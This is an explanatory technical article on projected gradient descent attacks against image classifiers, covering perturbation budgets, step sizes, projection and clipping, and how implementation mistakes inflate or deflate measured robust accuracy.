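# Multi-step projected gradient attacks: how step size and budget clipping affect measured adversarial robustness

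## What robust accuracy measures and what an attack can show

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A classifier can do very well on ordinary photographs and still fail on altered copies that a person cannot tell from the originals. To measure robustness, researchers attack the classifier by searching for a change to each test picture that causes a wrong answer, then report the percentage of pictures for which the search finds none. They most often use projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes a picture in many small steps and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. The percentage depends on how well the search worked as well as on the model, so people who report or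 read it need to know what the search could have missed.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. The difference between that input and the original is the perturbation, written δ.

### The loss and its gradient

A classifier turns a picture x into a list of numbers, the logits, one for each class. Its prediction is the class with the largest logit. Both training and attacking need a single number for how wrong the model is on a picture whose true class is y, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class:

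$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad L(x,y)=-\ln p_y$$

For example, a model with three classes might give a picture of a cat logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog, so the probability of cat is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If a small change to the picture moves the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1, the probability of cat falls to 0.35, the loss rises to 1.05, and the model predicts dog.

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack holds the weights fixed and optimises over the input (lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*). To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. It has one entry for every colour value in the picture, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes all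 the entries in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

### The threat model and the budget

A robustness claim is meaningful only if it comes with a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the standard test, the attacker tries to make the model predict any wrong class (an untargeted attack) rather than a chosen one (a targeted attack). The attacker also has complete knowledge of the model and can read its weights and compute gradients, which makes this a white-box attack. Few real attackers know that much, but the US standards agency NIST (2025) says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the main reason to assume it is to test against the worst case.

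The capability is a limit on the size of δ, the perturbation budget ε. Size requires a norm, and two are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the l2 norm is straight-line distance. The norm ball is the set of all inputs within ε of the original. It is a box with sides of length 2ε under l∞ and is round under l2.

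Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and evaluation code usually divides by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. An l∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker move each of a pixel's red, green and blue values by up to eight levels in either direction. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, while a red value of 3 can only end up between 0 and 11 because valid images have no negative colour values.

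That budget is the convention for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes. The usual budget for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes, is 4/255. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fixed both values in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, along with an l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. MNIST, a set of 28×28 grey handwritten digits, has a customary l∞ budget of 0.3, or about 76 levels out of 255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used 0.25 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and justified a large budget by pointing out that an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily.

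A budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 × 3), and changing all of them by the full l∞ budget of 8/255 produces an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget of 0.5. An l2 attacker can also change a single colour value by 127 levels, while the l∞ budget allows only 8.

Researchers pick these values so that the true class of the picture should stay the same everywhere in the ball, which lets them count every changed prediction as an error. The ball still represents real attackers poorly, since they may rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the test as a minimum. They argue that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too, though passing is little evidence of robustness under those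 models.

### Ten pictures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that no perturbation within the budget can change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, write it as a probability over pictures X with true classes Y:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f,\varepsilon)=\mathbb{P}\{f(X)=Y\ \text{and}\ f(x')=f(X)\ \text{for every } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } X\}$$

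At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, and it cannot rise as ε grows. In practice, evaluators compute it on a finite test set.

Each picture has too many allowed versions to check every one. If colour values move in whole levels, a single CIFAR-10 picture has up to 17 choices for each of 3,072 values, or roughly $10^{3780}$ allowed versions. Random sampling barely helps. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. So evaluators either use an attack to search for an error or use a program called a verifier to try to prove that no error exists. The table below shows what each method could report for an invented model and ten test pictures.

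| Pictures | True state | Weak attack | Stronger attack | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | robust | no error found | no error found | proof |
| 5 | robust | no error found | no error found | no proof |
| 6 | vulnerable | no error found | no error found | no proof |
| 7–8 | vulnerable | no error found | error found | no proof |
| 9 | vulnerable | error found | error found | no proof |
| 10 | wrong before any attack | counted as wrong | counted as wrong | counted as wrong |
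| Accuracy | 50% | 80% | 60% | 40% |

Clean accuracy here is 90% and robust accuracy is 50%. A successful attack produces an altered picture within the budget that the model gets wrong, which anyone can check. When an attack fails, the picture may be robust, or the attack may have missed an alteration that would have worked. Both cases are counted as robust, so the measured figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy for the test pictures.

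In the table, the same model's robust accuracy is 20 percentage points higher under the weak attack than under the stronger one. Such overestimates can be unintentional. Croce and colleagues list a poorly chosen step size or number of iterations among the causes of overestimated robustness, and NIST describes a history of published defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against more powerful ones.

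A proof errs in the opposite direction. One kind, which Brau and colleagues explain at length, uses networks whose logits cannot change faster than a known rate. Suppose no logit can move by more than K times the l∞ size of the perturbation. The gap between the two largest logits can then shrink by at most twice that amount, so a gap of g guarantees the prediction out to a distance of g/(2K). With g = 3 and K = 40 the distance is 0.0375, a little more than 8/255, and the prediction has a certificate. With g = 2 the distance is only 0.025. The picture may well be robust anyway, but this method cannot show it. (A certificate also establishes only that the prediction is stable. A model can be stably wrong, which is why picture 10 does not count.)

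Other verifiers work on the logits directly. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) states that no attack within the budget can succeed if the true class's smallest lead over each rival class anywhere in the ball is positive. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, so no known method is fast on every large case. Practical verifiers therefore often use an underestimate of the lead that is faster to compute, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that a loose underestimate leaves robust inputs uncertified. Certified accuracy, the share of pictures with both a correct prediction and a proof, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

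The two bounds give evaluators a consistency check. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy beside accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On the same images and budget, the AutoAttack figure can't be lower than the certified one unless the verifier or the attack has a bug. When the two figures are far apart, Croce and colleagues trust the attack more, because certificates often understate robustness badly, especially for models that weren't trained for certification. Their leaderboard therefore reports only upper bounds. That seems reasonable for ranking large models, but it makes the ranking depend entirely on the quality of the attack.

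### The attack as a maximisation, and its one-step solution

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, state the attacker's problem as a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The attacker uses the loss as a proxy for wrong predictions, which are what the evaluator counts. With ten classes, a loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 means that the true class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. A loss above ln 10 ≈ 2.30 means that the true class has less than a tenth, so another class has a higher probability and the prediction is wrong. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. Attackers still use the loss because it has a useful gradient, whereas the correctness of a prediction is constant almost everywhere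 and so gives no direction for changing the input.

Goodfellow and colleagues found a shortcut. Near x, treat the loss as a linear function of the perturbation:

$$L(x+\delta,y)\approx L(x,y)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i,\qquad g=\nabla_x L(x,y)$$

Each term of the sum involves one colour value, and the l∞ limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where $g_i$ is positive the best choice is $\delta_i=+\varepsilon$, and where it is negative the best choice is $\delta_i=-\varepsilon$. Together these choices are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

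$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The loss rises by $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$ under the linear approximation. If the n entries of the gradient have average magnitude m, the rise is εmn, which grows with the number of colour values although no single value changes by more than ε. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel, so their typical effect is only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$ for entries of equal magnitude, about 55 times smaller on a CIFAR-10 picture. This is why a classifier can tolerate visible noise and still fail on a perturbation too small to see.

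For some models, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation in the box. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25. The gradient of such a model has the same signs everywhere, so no other perturbation in the box increases the loss more. The remaining 1% is therefore the model's true robust accuracy on those digits.

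There is no such guarantee for deep networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) state in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM finds the best perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the ball. When the loss is curved, the error of the linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation size, so doubling the step roughly quadruples the error.

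FGSM can miss an adversarial example that lies within the budget. Suppose a model chooses between two classes, the budget is eight levels, and the loss after moving t levels in the FGSM direction is 0.5 + 0.2t − 0.025t². The slope at the start is 0.2, so the linear approximation predicts a loss of 2.1 at t = 8. The actual loss there is 0.5, the same as at the start, and the prediction is still correct. At t = 4, however, the loss is 0.9, which is above ln 2, the threshold at which a two-class model changes its prediction. FGSM tests only t = 8, so the evaluator wrongly records the image as robust.

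Real networks can bend in just this way. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, took a model that had trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255 and tested it with FGSM steps of different lengths. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 and stayed unexpectedly high at 6/255, although the larger budget contains every perturbation that the smaller one allows. (In models of this kind FGSM accuracy can even exceed clean accuracy while a multi-step attack breaks almost every picture.)

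Training alone can produce the curvature. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes how a defence that shrinks the gradient at the training points leaves a loss surface that bends sharply close to them, so the slope at such a point carries almost no information about the rest of the ball. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on ordinary networks being too linear, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured significant non-linear behaviour even within small perturbations, and more of it along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This finding is compatible with FGSM often working, because many small bends need not change the overall slope much, but it does mean that a single gradient can't be relied on to describe the loss across the whole ball.

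## How the attack takes its steps

PGD takes a short step, computes a new gradient at the new point, and repeats, whereas FGSM uses only one gradient. The lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues describe PGD as repeated FGSM, with a correction whenever a step leaves the box.

Write $x^t$ for the picture after t steps. The update under an l∞ budget is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

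Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set by the nearest point inside it. For an l∞ budget, that means cutting each colour value back to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. A single step with α = ε from the original picture is FGSM. (The attack climbs the loss, yet its name has "descent" in it because optimisation methods conventionally minimise, and raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

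In pseudocode, the whole attack on one picture is:

```
δ = random point in the norm ball        (or zero)
δ = project(δ)
repeat T times:
    if predict(x + δ) is not y: return x + δ
    g = gradient of L(x + δ, y) with respect to the input
    δ = project(δ + α * sign(g))
if predict(x + δ) is not y: return x + δ
return "no error found"
```

The forward pass that computes the loss also produces the logits, so checking the prediction inside the loop requires no extra pass. Only the check after the last step needs another forward pass. A run of T steps therefore takes about T times as much computation as FGSM.

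Each step has to use the gradient at the current point. The update printed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the paper that established PGD, has the gradient at x instead of $x^t$, which is evidently a slip. If the gradient were fixed at x, every step would have the same signs, and an attack starting from the original picture would take several steps to reach the corner that FGSM reaches in one.

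### The steepest direction depends on the norm

At each step, the attacker wants the small move s that raises the loss most, judged by the linear approximation at the current point:

$$\max_{s}\ \sum_i g_i s_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|s\|\le\alpha$$

Under the l∞ norm, FGSM solves this same problem with ε in place of α. The solution is $s=\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, and the predicted rise is $\alpha\sum_i|g_i|$.

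Under the l2 norm the limit applies to the length of the whole step, so a large move in one colour value leaves less for the others. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_i g_i s_i\le\|g\|_2\,\|s\|_2\le\alpha\|g\|_2$$

and both sides are equal only when s points the same way as g and uses the full length α. The best step is therefore the gradient divided by its length, $s=\alpha\,g/\|g\|_2$. For a gradient of (3, −4) and α = 1, the l∞ step is (1, −1) with a predicted rise of 7, and the l2 step is (0.6, −0.8) with a predicted rise of 5.

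*Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (Leplat, Mayorga and colleagues, 2025) proves the general rule that covers both cases. It describes the step size as the radius of a trust region, the neighbourhood in which the method relies on the linear approximation. The rule also covers the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. Under this norm, the best step changes only the colour value with the largest gradient entry, so the attack is very slow. The CleverHans attack library stops with an error if a user asks for ordinary PGD under an l1 budget. The stated reason is that each step would change only one pixel.

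### What the sign does for the step size

Steepest ascent determines the direction of a step but not its length. In *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, a study of methods for training networks, Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) separate the two and replace the hard limit on the step with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|s\|^2$. For the l∞ norm, the best direction is still the sign of the gradient (reversed, since training lowers the loss), but the length becomes $\sum_i|g_i|/\lambda$, so the steps shrink where the gradient is small. PGD moves by α every time, whatever the size of the gradient.

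Mądry and colleagues say that using the sign of the gradient "makes the choice of the step size simpler". Every colour value with a non-zero gradient entry moves by exactly α before projection, whatever the model. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value needs four steps in one direction to get from the centre of the box to its edge, and ten steps can move it at most 20/255 in total.

When an attack steps along the raw gradient, the length of the step depends on the size of the gradient as well as on α. In a model with two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss equals 1 − p times the gradient of the logit difference (wrong class minus true class), where p is the probability the model gives the true class. If p is 0.9 on one picture and 0.9999 on another, and the gradient of the logit difference is the same size on both, the same α gives a step 1,000 times shorter on the second.

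In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared sign steps with raw-gradient steps. They searched step sizes from 0.2ε to 2ε for the sign and from 1 to 30,000 and beyond for the raw gradient. After seven steps, the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model trained on attacked images was 43.2% under the sign attack and 44.5% under the raw-gradient attack. The sign attack had by then pushed 87% of the colour values to the edge of the box, compared with 59% for the raw gradient, which left many values where they began.

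The gap between the sign and the raw gradient varied a lot between models. It was almost five points on one CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 16/255, while on an ImageNet model with a budget of 4/255 the raw gradient did slightly better. Yang and colleagues also tried a raw-gradient attack that clips only the copy of the perturbation shown to the model and lets the running total exceed the budget. It reached 42.9% on the first model, a little better than the sign. So a strong l∞ attack doesn't strictly need the sign, but without it the evaluator has to search a much wider range of step sizes to find a good one.

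Evaluators who drop the sign and don't do that search can greatly overestimate robustness. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated the original evaluation of a defence that tries to detect attacked pictures. That evaluation used raw gradients and 50 steps, and it gave a robust accuracy of 77% on 100 pictures. With normalised gradients and 100 steps, robust accuracy was 1%. They changed both settings together, so the drop can't be attributed to normalisation alone, but they found that the raw gradients were too small for the attack to make progress.

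### A run by hand

Suppose a model sees two pixel values and chooses between two classes. The budget is ε = 3 levels, the step size is α = 1 level, and both pixels are far from 0 and 255. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, and let the true class's logit exceed the other by

$$m(a,b)=1-0.4a+0.5(b-1.8)^2$$

The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. The prediction is wrong when m is negative, which is when the loss is above ln 2 ≈ 0.693. With $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$ as the probability of the true class, the gradient of the loss is

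$$\nabla L=(1-p)\,\big(0.4,\ 1.8-b\big)$$

Raising a always raises the loss. Raising b helps only until b reaches 1.8, and after that it hurts.

At the original picture, m = 1 + 0.5 × 3.24 = 2.62 and the gradient is (0.027, 0.122). Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to (3, 3), where m = 1 − 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.44 = 0.52 and the loss is 0.467. The loss is higher than at the original picture, but the prediction is still correct, so FGSM fails to cause an error.

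PGD starts from the same place with the same gradient, and the table follows it for four steps.

| Steps taken | (a, b) | Lead m | Loss | Gradient | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 2.62 | 0.070 | (0.027, 0.122) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.92 | 0.335 | (0.114, 0.228) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 0.22 | 0.589 | (0.178, −0.089) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
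| 3 | (3, 1) | 0.12 | 0.635 | (0.188, 0.376) | (4, 2) | (3, 2) |
| 4 | (3, 2) | −0.18 | 0.787 | | | |

At (2, 2) the second pixel has passed 1.8, so its gradient entry turns negative and the attack lowers that pixel by one level. FGSM could not account for this change because it uses only the gradient at the original picture. The next step would take the first pixel to 4, which is outside the budget, so clipping returns it to 3. At (3, 2) the lead is 1 − 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = −0.18, the loss is above 0.693, and the model misclassifies the picture.

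Errors in this box are rare. The lead is negative only where a is above 2.5 and b is close to 1.8. That region covers about 1.2% of the box, so a random perturbation would probably miss it.

### Counting a success at any step

The gradient at (3, 2) is (0.218, −0.109). If the run continues past its success, the fifth step goes to (4, 1), and clipping moves the point back to (3, 1), where the lead is 0.12 and the prediction is correct again. The sixth step returns to (3, 2), and the attack alternates between these two points from then on. For the same model and original picture, code that checks only the final picture would report a success after 4, 6 or 8 steps and a failure after 5, 7 or 9.

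An adversarial example found halfway through a run is as valid as one found at the end, so the attack should either stop at the first error or keep the best picture it has found, but a lot of code has done neither. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four widely used libraries (CleverHans, Foolbox, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last picture even when an earlier one had fooled the model. The CleverHans loop, for example, runs for a set number of iterations without checking the model's prediction.

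Pintor and colleagues call this a silent success, and measured how often it happened when they reran the original evaluations of several defences. It affected 23% of the pictures for a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and 33% for one that randomly transforms its input. Both defences make the loss very uneven, so an attack easily steps off an error it has just found. On a model with a smooth loss, where the attack settles down, the problem didn't appear. (With a random defence, a single wrong prediction may also be luck, so an evaluator should run the model on that picture again before counting it.)

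*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, still describes returning the last image as typical. The benchmark avoids this problem without editing the attacks by wrapping the model in code that records every query and keeps the best adversarial example.

### From the basic iterative method to PGD

Most of the loop is older than the name PGD. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked digit classifiers and detectors of malicious PDF files. Their algorithm took fixed-length steps along a normalised gradient, projected the result back whenever it went beyond a maximum distance from the original, and stopped when the objective no longer improved.

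Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, built the l∞ version by repeating FGSM with a small step and clipping after each one. They called it the basic iterative method. It started at the original picture and used α = 1 level. For a budget of ε levels the number of steps was

$$\min(\varepsilon+4,\ 1.25\,\varepsilon)$$

For ε = 4 the two terms are 8 and 5, so the attack takes 5 steps. For ε = 8 they are 12 and 10, so it takes 10. For ε = 16 both are 20, and for larger ε the first term is smaller. A pixel needs ε steps to reach the edge of its range, so these runs have 1, 2 and 4 extra steps. Kurakin and colleagues chose the rule heuristically, to let the attack reach the edge while keeping the computation manageable. The rule leaves few steps for a pixel that first moves in the wrong direction to reverse and cross its range.

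Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM and the basic iterative method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The iterative method still produced better adversarial images than FGSM at budgets below 48 levels.

Mądry and colleagues kept most of the procedure but began each run at a random point in the ball, and sometimes repeated the run from new random points. They also recognised the method as projected gradient descent, a standard tool for optimising under constraints, which made the attack a general attempt to solve the maximisation problem. Carlini and colleagues call the two attacks nearly identical apart from the random start, and warn evaluators that running both adds little. CleverHans implements them as a single class, with a setting that switches the random start on or off.

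For an l∞ budget, the random start draws each colour value's change uniformly between −ε and ε. This moves the attack away from the original picture, where some defences leave the gradient almost useless, and lets separate runs reach different peaks of the loss. It doesn't improve every run. In the two-pixel model, a start at (−1, 0.5) puts the first pixel on the wrong side of the box, and the attack uses a step to bring it back. The run goes through (0, 1.5), (1, 2.5) and (2, 1.5) to (3, 2.5), where the lead is 0.045 and the prediction is still correct. It succeeds on the fifth step, at (3, 1.5), where the lead is −0.155.

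### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The attack so far is untargeted. The targeted version lowers the loss for the chosen wrong class instead of raising it for the true one, so the label changes and the step changes sign:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y_{\text{target}})\big)\Big)$$

On ImageNet, an untargeted attack often produces uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Kurakin and colleagues instead used a targeted attack, aiming for the class to which the model gave the lowest probability on the original image. The model misclassified most of the attacked images, even at fairly small budgets.

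Any wrong answer counts against robust accuracy, so a targeted attack looks like a harder way to reach the same result. It can still find errors that the untargeted one misses, because it climbs in a different direction. In terms of the logits, the untargeted gradient is

$$\nabla_x L(x,y)=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

The untargeted attack's gradient weights each wrong class by its current probability. In the earlier example with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog, dog has a probability of 0.114 and frog 0.042, so dog gets 73% of the weight on wrong classes. If the nearest error in the ball is frog, the untargeted attack may still step towards dog. An attack targeted at frog puts most of its weight on the difference between the frog and cat logits from the start.

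Carlini and colleagues recommend using both targeted and untargeted attacks and stating which one produced each result. The difference in measured accuracy can be small. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model was 93.2% accurate under 40 untargeted steps and 92.7% accurate under 40 targeted ones. Trying every wrong class takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, so evaluators have to choose a few targets when a dataset has many classes.

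A small demonstration suggests that the choice of library can matter more than the choice of target. SecML-Torch's tutorial *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* runs three implementations of PGD on five CIFAR-10 pictures with the same budget, step size and number of steps, and no random start. In the untargeted test, two implementations fooled the model on all five pictures and the third, Foolbox, on four. With dog as the target, the same two succeeded on all five, but Foolbox succeeded on only one. Five pictures are far too few to rank the libraries, but the results show that matching settings don't guarantee the same attack.

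## How projection and clipping enforce the perturbation budget

A mistake in PGD's projection can make the measured robust accuracy too high or too low. When every perturbation stays within the budget, the measured figure is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. If the projection lets perturbations exceed the budget, the evaluation may count errors that the threat model excludes, so the true robust accuracy may be higher than the measured figure.

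### From a proposed step to an allowed picture

Let x be the original picture and u the point that the attack reaches after a step, before projection. For an l∞ budget, the projection clips the change in each colour value to between −ε and ε:

$$\delta_i=\min\big(\varepsilon,\ \max(-\varepsilon,\ u_i-x_i)\big)$$

Clipping gives the nearest allowed point because the limit applies to each value separately, so moving an out-of-range value to the nearest end of its interval doesn't affect the others.

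Under l2, the projection shrinks an overlong change to length ε and keeps its direction:

$$\delta=(u-x)\cdot\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|u-x\|_2}\Big)$$

For example, a proposed change of (0.3, −0.4) has length 0.5. With ε = 0.2, the l∞ projection gives (0.2, −0.2) and the l2 projection gives (0.12, −0.16).

The result must also be a valid image, so the attack then clips every colour value to between 0 and 1. Suppose a dark pixel has the value 0.02 and ε is 0.03. The budget allows values from −0.01 to 0.05, but the valid range raises the lower limit to 0. If a step moves the pixel to −0.02, the budget clip raises it to −0.01 and the range clip then raises it to 0. The attacker can therefore darken this pixel by only 0.02, two thirds of ε. A pixel that is already black, as most are in an MNIST image, can only get lighter, so the lower half of its budget interval is unusable.

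Papers often leave the range clip out of their formulas. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) gives one update for both norms and defines the allowed set by the norm alone. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, also includes only the projection onto the ball in the formula, but states in the text that the attack clips its inputs to [0, 1]. Anyone who codes the attack from the formula alone may omit the range clip.

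For l∞, the two clips together are an exact projection. Each colour value has one interval from the budget and one from the valid range, and the original value lies in both. The overlap is a single interval from $\max(0,x_i-\varepsilon)$ to $\min(1,x_i+\varepsilon)$, and the two clips, in either order, give its nearest point. Kurakin and colleagues wrote them as one formula, for colour values from 0 to 255:

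$$\mathrm{Clip}_{X,\varepsilon}\{X'\}=\min\big\{255,\ X+\varepsilon,\ \max\{0,\ X-\varepsilon,\ X'\}\big\}$$

Here X is the original image, however many steps the attack has taken, and X′ is the image after the latest step.

Under l2, projecting onto the ball and then clipping to the valid range gives a valid image, but generally not the one nearest to the point before projection. Suppose the original has two colour values, (0.5, 0.95), the budget is ε = 0.2, and a step of length 0.4 along (0.6, 0.8) leads to (0.74, 1.27). Projection shortens the step to length 0.2, giving (0.62, 1.11), and clipping changes this to (0.62, 1.0). The total change is now (0.12, 0.05), with a length of 0.13, so about a third of the budget is unused.

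The exact projection is about (0.694, 1.0). The second value can rise by only 0.05, which leaves $\sqrt{0.2^2-0.05^2}\approx0.194$ for the first. In general, the exact l2 projection multiplies the proposed change by a common factor s and then clips to the range:

$$z_i=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x_i+s\,(u_i-x_i)\big)$$

The right s is the largest value up to 1 for which the clipped change has length at most ε. A program can find it by bisection, because the length of the clipped change never decreases as s increases. In the example, s is about 0.81, whereas shrinking before clipping uses 0.5.

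Further steps don't fully restore the lost perturbation length. If the gradient kept the same direction and the attack kept taking steps of length 0.4, it would settle near (0.644, 1.0), a perturbation of length 0.152. With steps of length 0.05, it would settle near (0.684, 1.0), a perturbation of length 0.191. Shorter steps overshoot the range by less, so they leave less of the budget unused.

### Why the range matters most for l1

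Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, showed that this loss is most serious for l1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. The usual l2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over all the colour values, changes each by about 2.3 levels out of 255, so only values very close to black or full brightness reach the limit of the range. An l1 attack instead makes large changes to a few values. Croce and Hein use an l1 radius of 12 for CIFAR-10, and because no value can change by more than 1 on a 0-to-1 scale, the attack has to change at least 12 values to use the whole budget.

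The l1 projection also increases the waste. It subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every change and sets changes smaller than λ to zero. Suppose the original is (0.9, 0.4), the l1 budget is 0.5, and a step produces a change of (0.6, 0.3). The sizes add up to 0.9, so the projection subtracts 0.2 from each and leaves (0.4, 0.1). Clipping to the valid range then cuts the first change to 0.1, so the attack uses only 0.2 of its budget. The projection shrank the second change to make room for a change in the first value that was outside the valid range anyway.

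Croce and Hein's exact projection takes the range into account before it decides how much to subtract. Writing $\gamma_i$ for the room between the original value and the end of the range in the direction of the move, the size of each change is

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(|u_i-x_i|-\lambda,\ \gamma_i)\big)$$

with λ = 0 if the sizes then fit the budget, and otherwise the λ that makes them add up to ε. In the example, λ is 0 and the change is (0.1, 0.3), twice as much in total. The computation needs a sort of the colour values and takes about as long as the ordinary l1 projection.

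Two earlier l1 versions of PGD projected onto the l1 ball and then clipped to the valid input range. Croce and Hein proved that the result is never farther from the original input in l1 distance than the exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the range, and that under mild conditions it is strictly closer. In their simulations of attack steps that changed fewer than 50 values, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the ball, while projecting and then clipping landed far inside. SLIDE, one of the earlier attacks, changes 31 values per step on CIFAR-10, so large parts of its allowed set were hard to reach.

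The range also changes the best direction for a step. The steepest l1 step would change a single colour value if values were unbounded. Because each value must stay between 0 and 1, the best step moves values to the end of their range, starting with those that have the largest gradients, until the budget runs out. If the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each has room to move 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 covers about 25 of them.

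When Croce and Hein added the exact projection to existing attacks, measured robust accuracy fell in almost all cases, but only slightly. Their own attack lowered it more. With 100 iterations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it gave lower robust accuracy than SLIDE on 11 of 12 models, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points. SLIDE gave the lower figure on the remaining model, which is known for gradients that are unreliable for attacks. The projection explains only part of these gaps, because the new attack also adjusts its step size and the number of values it changes. Published l1 figures could be far too high, as with one model whose reported robust accuracy of 59.6% fell to 7.6% under Croce and Hein's full set of l1 attacks.

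The weakness carries over to adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked pictures. When Croce and Hein trained a model with ten-step SLIDE, its accuracy under their stronger attack fell to nearly zero partway through, although it still resisted SLIDE very well. Training with ten steps of their own attack avoided the collapse and produced a model with 60.3% robust accuracy, compared with 51.9% for the best earlier model. They have no firm explanation but suspect that SLIDE's examples all change about the same number of values, so the model never trains on the rest of the allowed set.

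### Mistakes that change the budget

Most evaluations use the l∞ norm, where the projection is simple to write but easy to get slightly wrong. The table uses a stated budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255.

| Mistake | What the attack can actually do | Effect on measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping around the previous picture | change a colour value by up to 20/255 | lowers it |
| Clipping the step instead of the picture | change a colour value by up to 20/255 | lowers it |
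| Clipping around the random start | change a colour value by up to 16/255 | lowers it |
| Leaving out the range clip | use colours that no picture can have | lowers it |
| Applying ε to normalised values | change a colour value by only about 2/255 | raises it |
| Ignoring 8-bit rounding | use colours between whole levels | usually lowers it slightly |

An attack that clips around the previous iterate instead of the original image limits the size of each step to ε, but not the total perturbation. If ε is 8/255 and the step size is 2/255, every step is already within the limit, so the clip does nothing. The total perturbation is then limited only by the number of iterations times the step size, so each extra iteration enlarges the effective budget.

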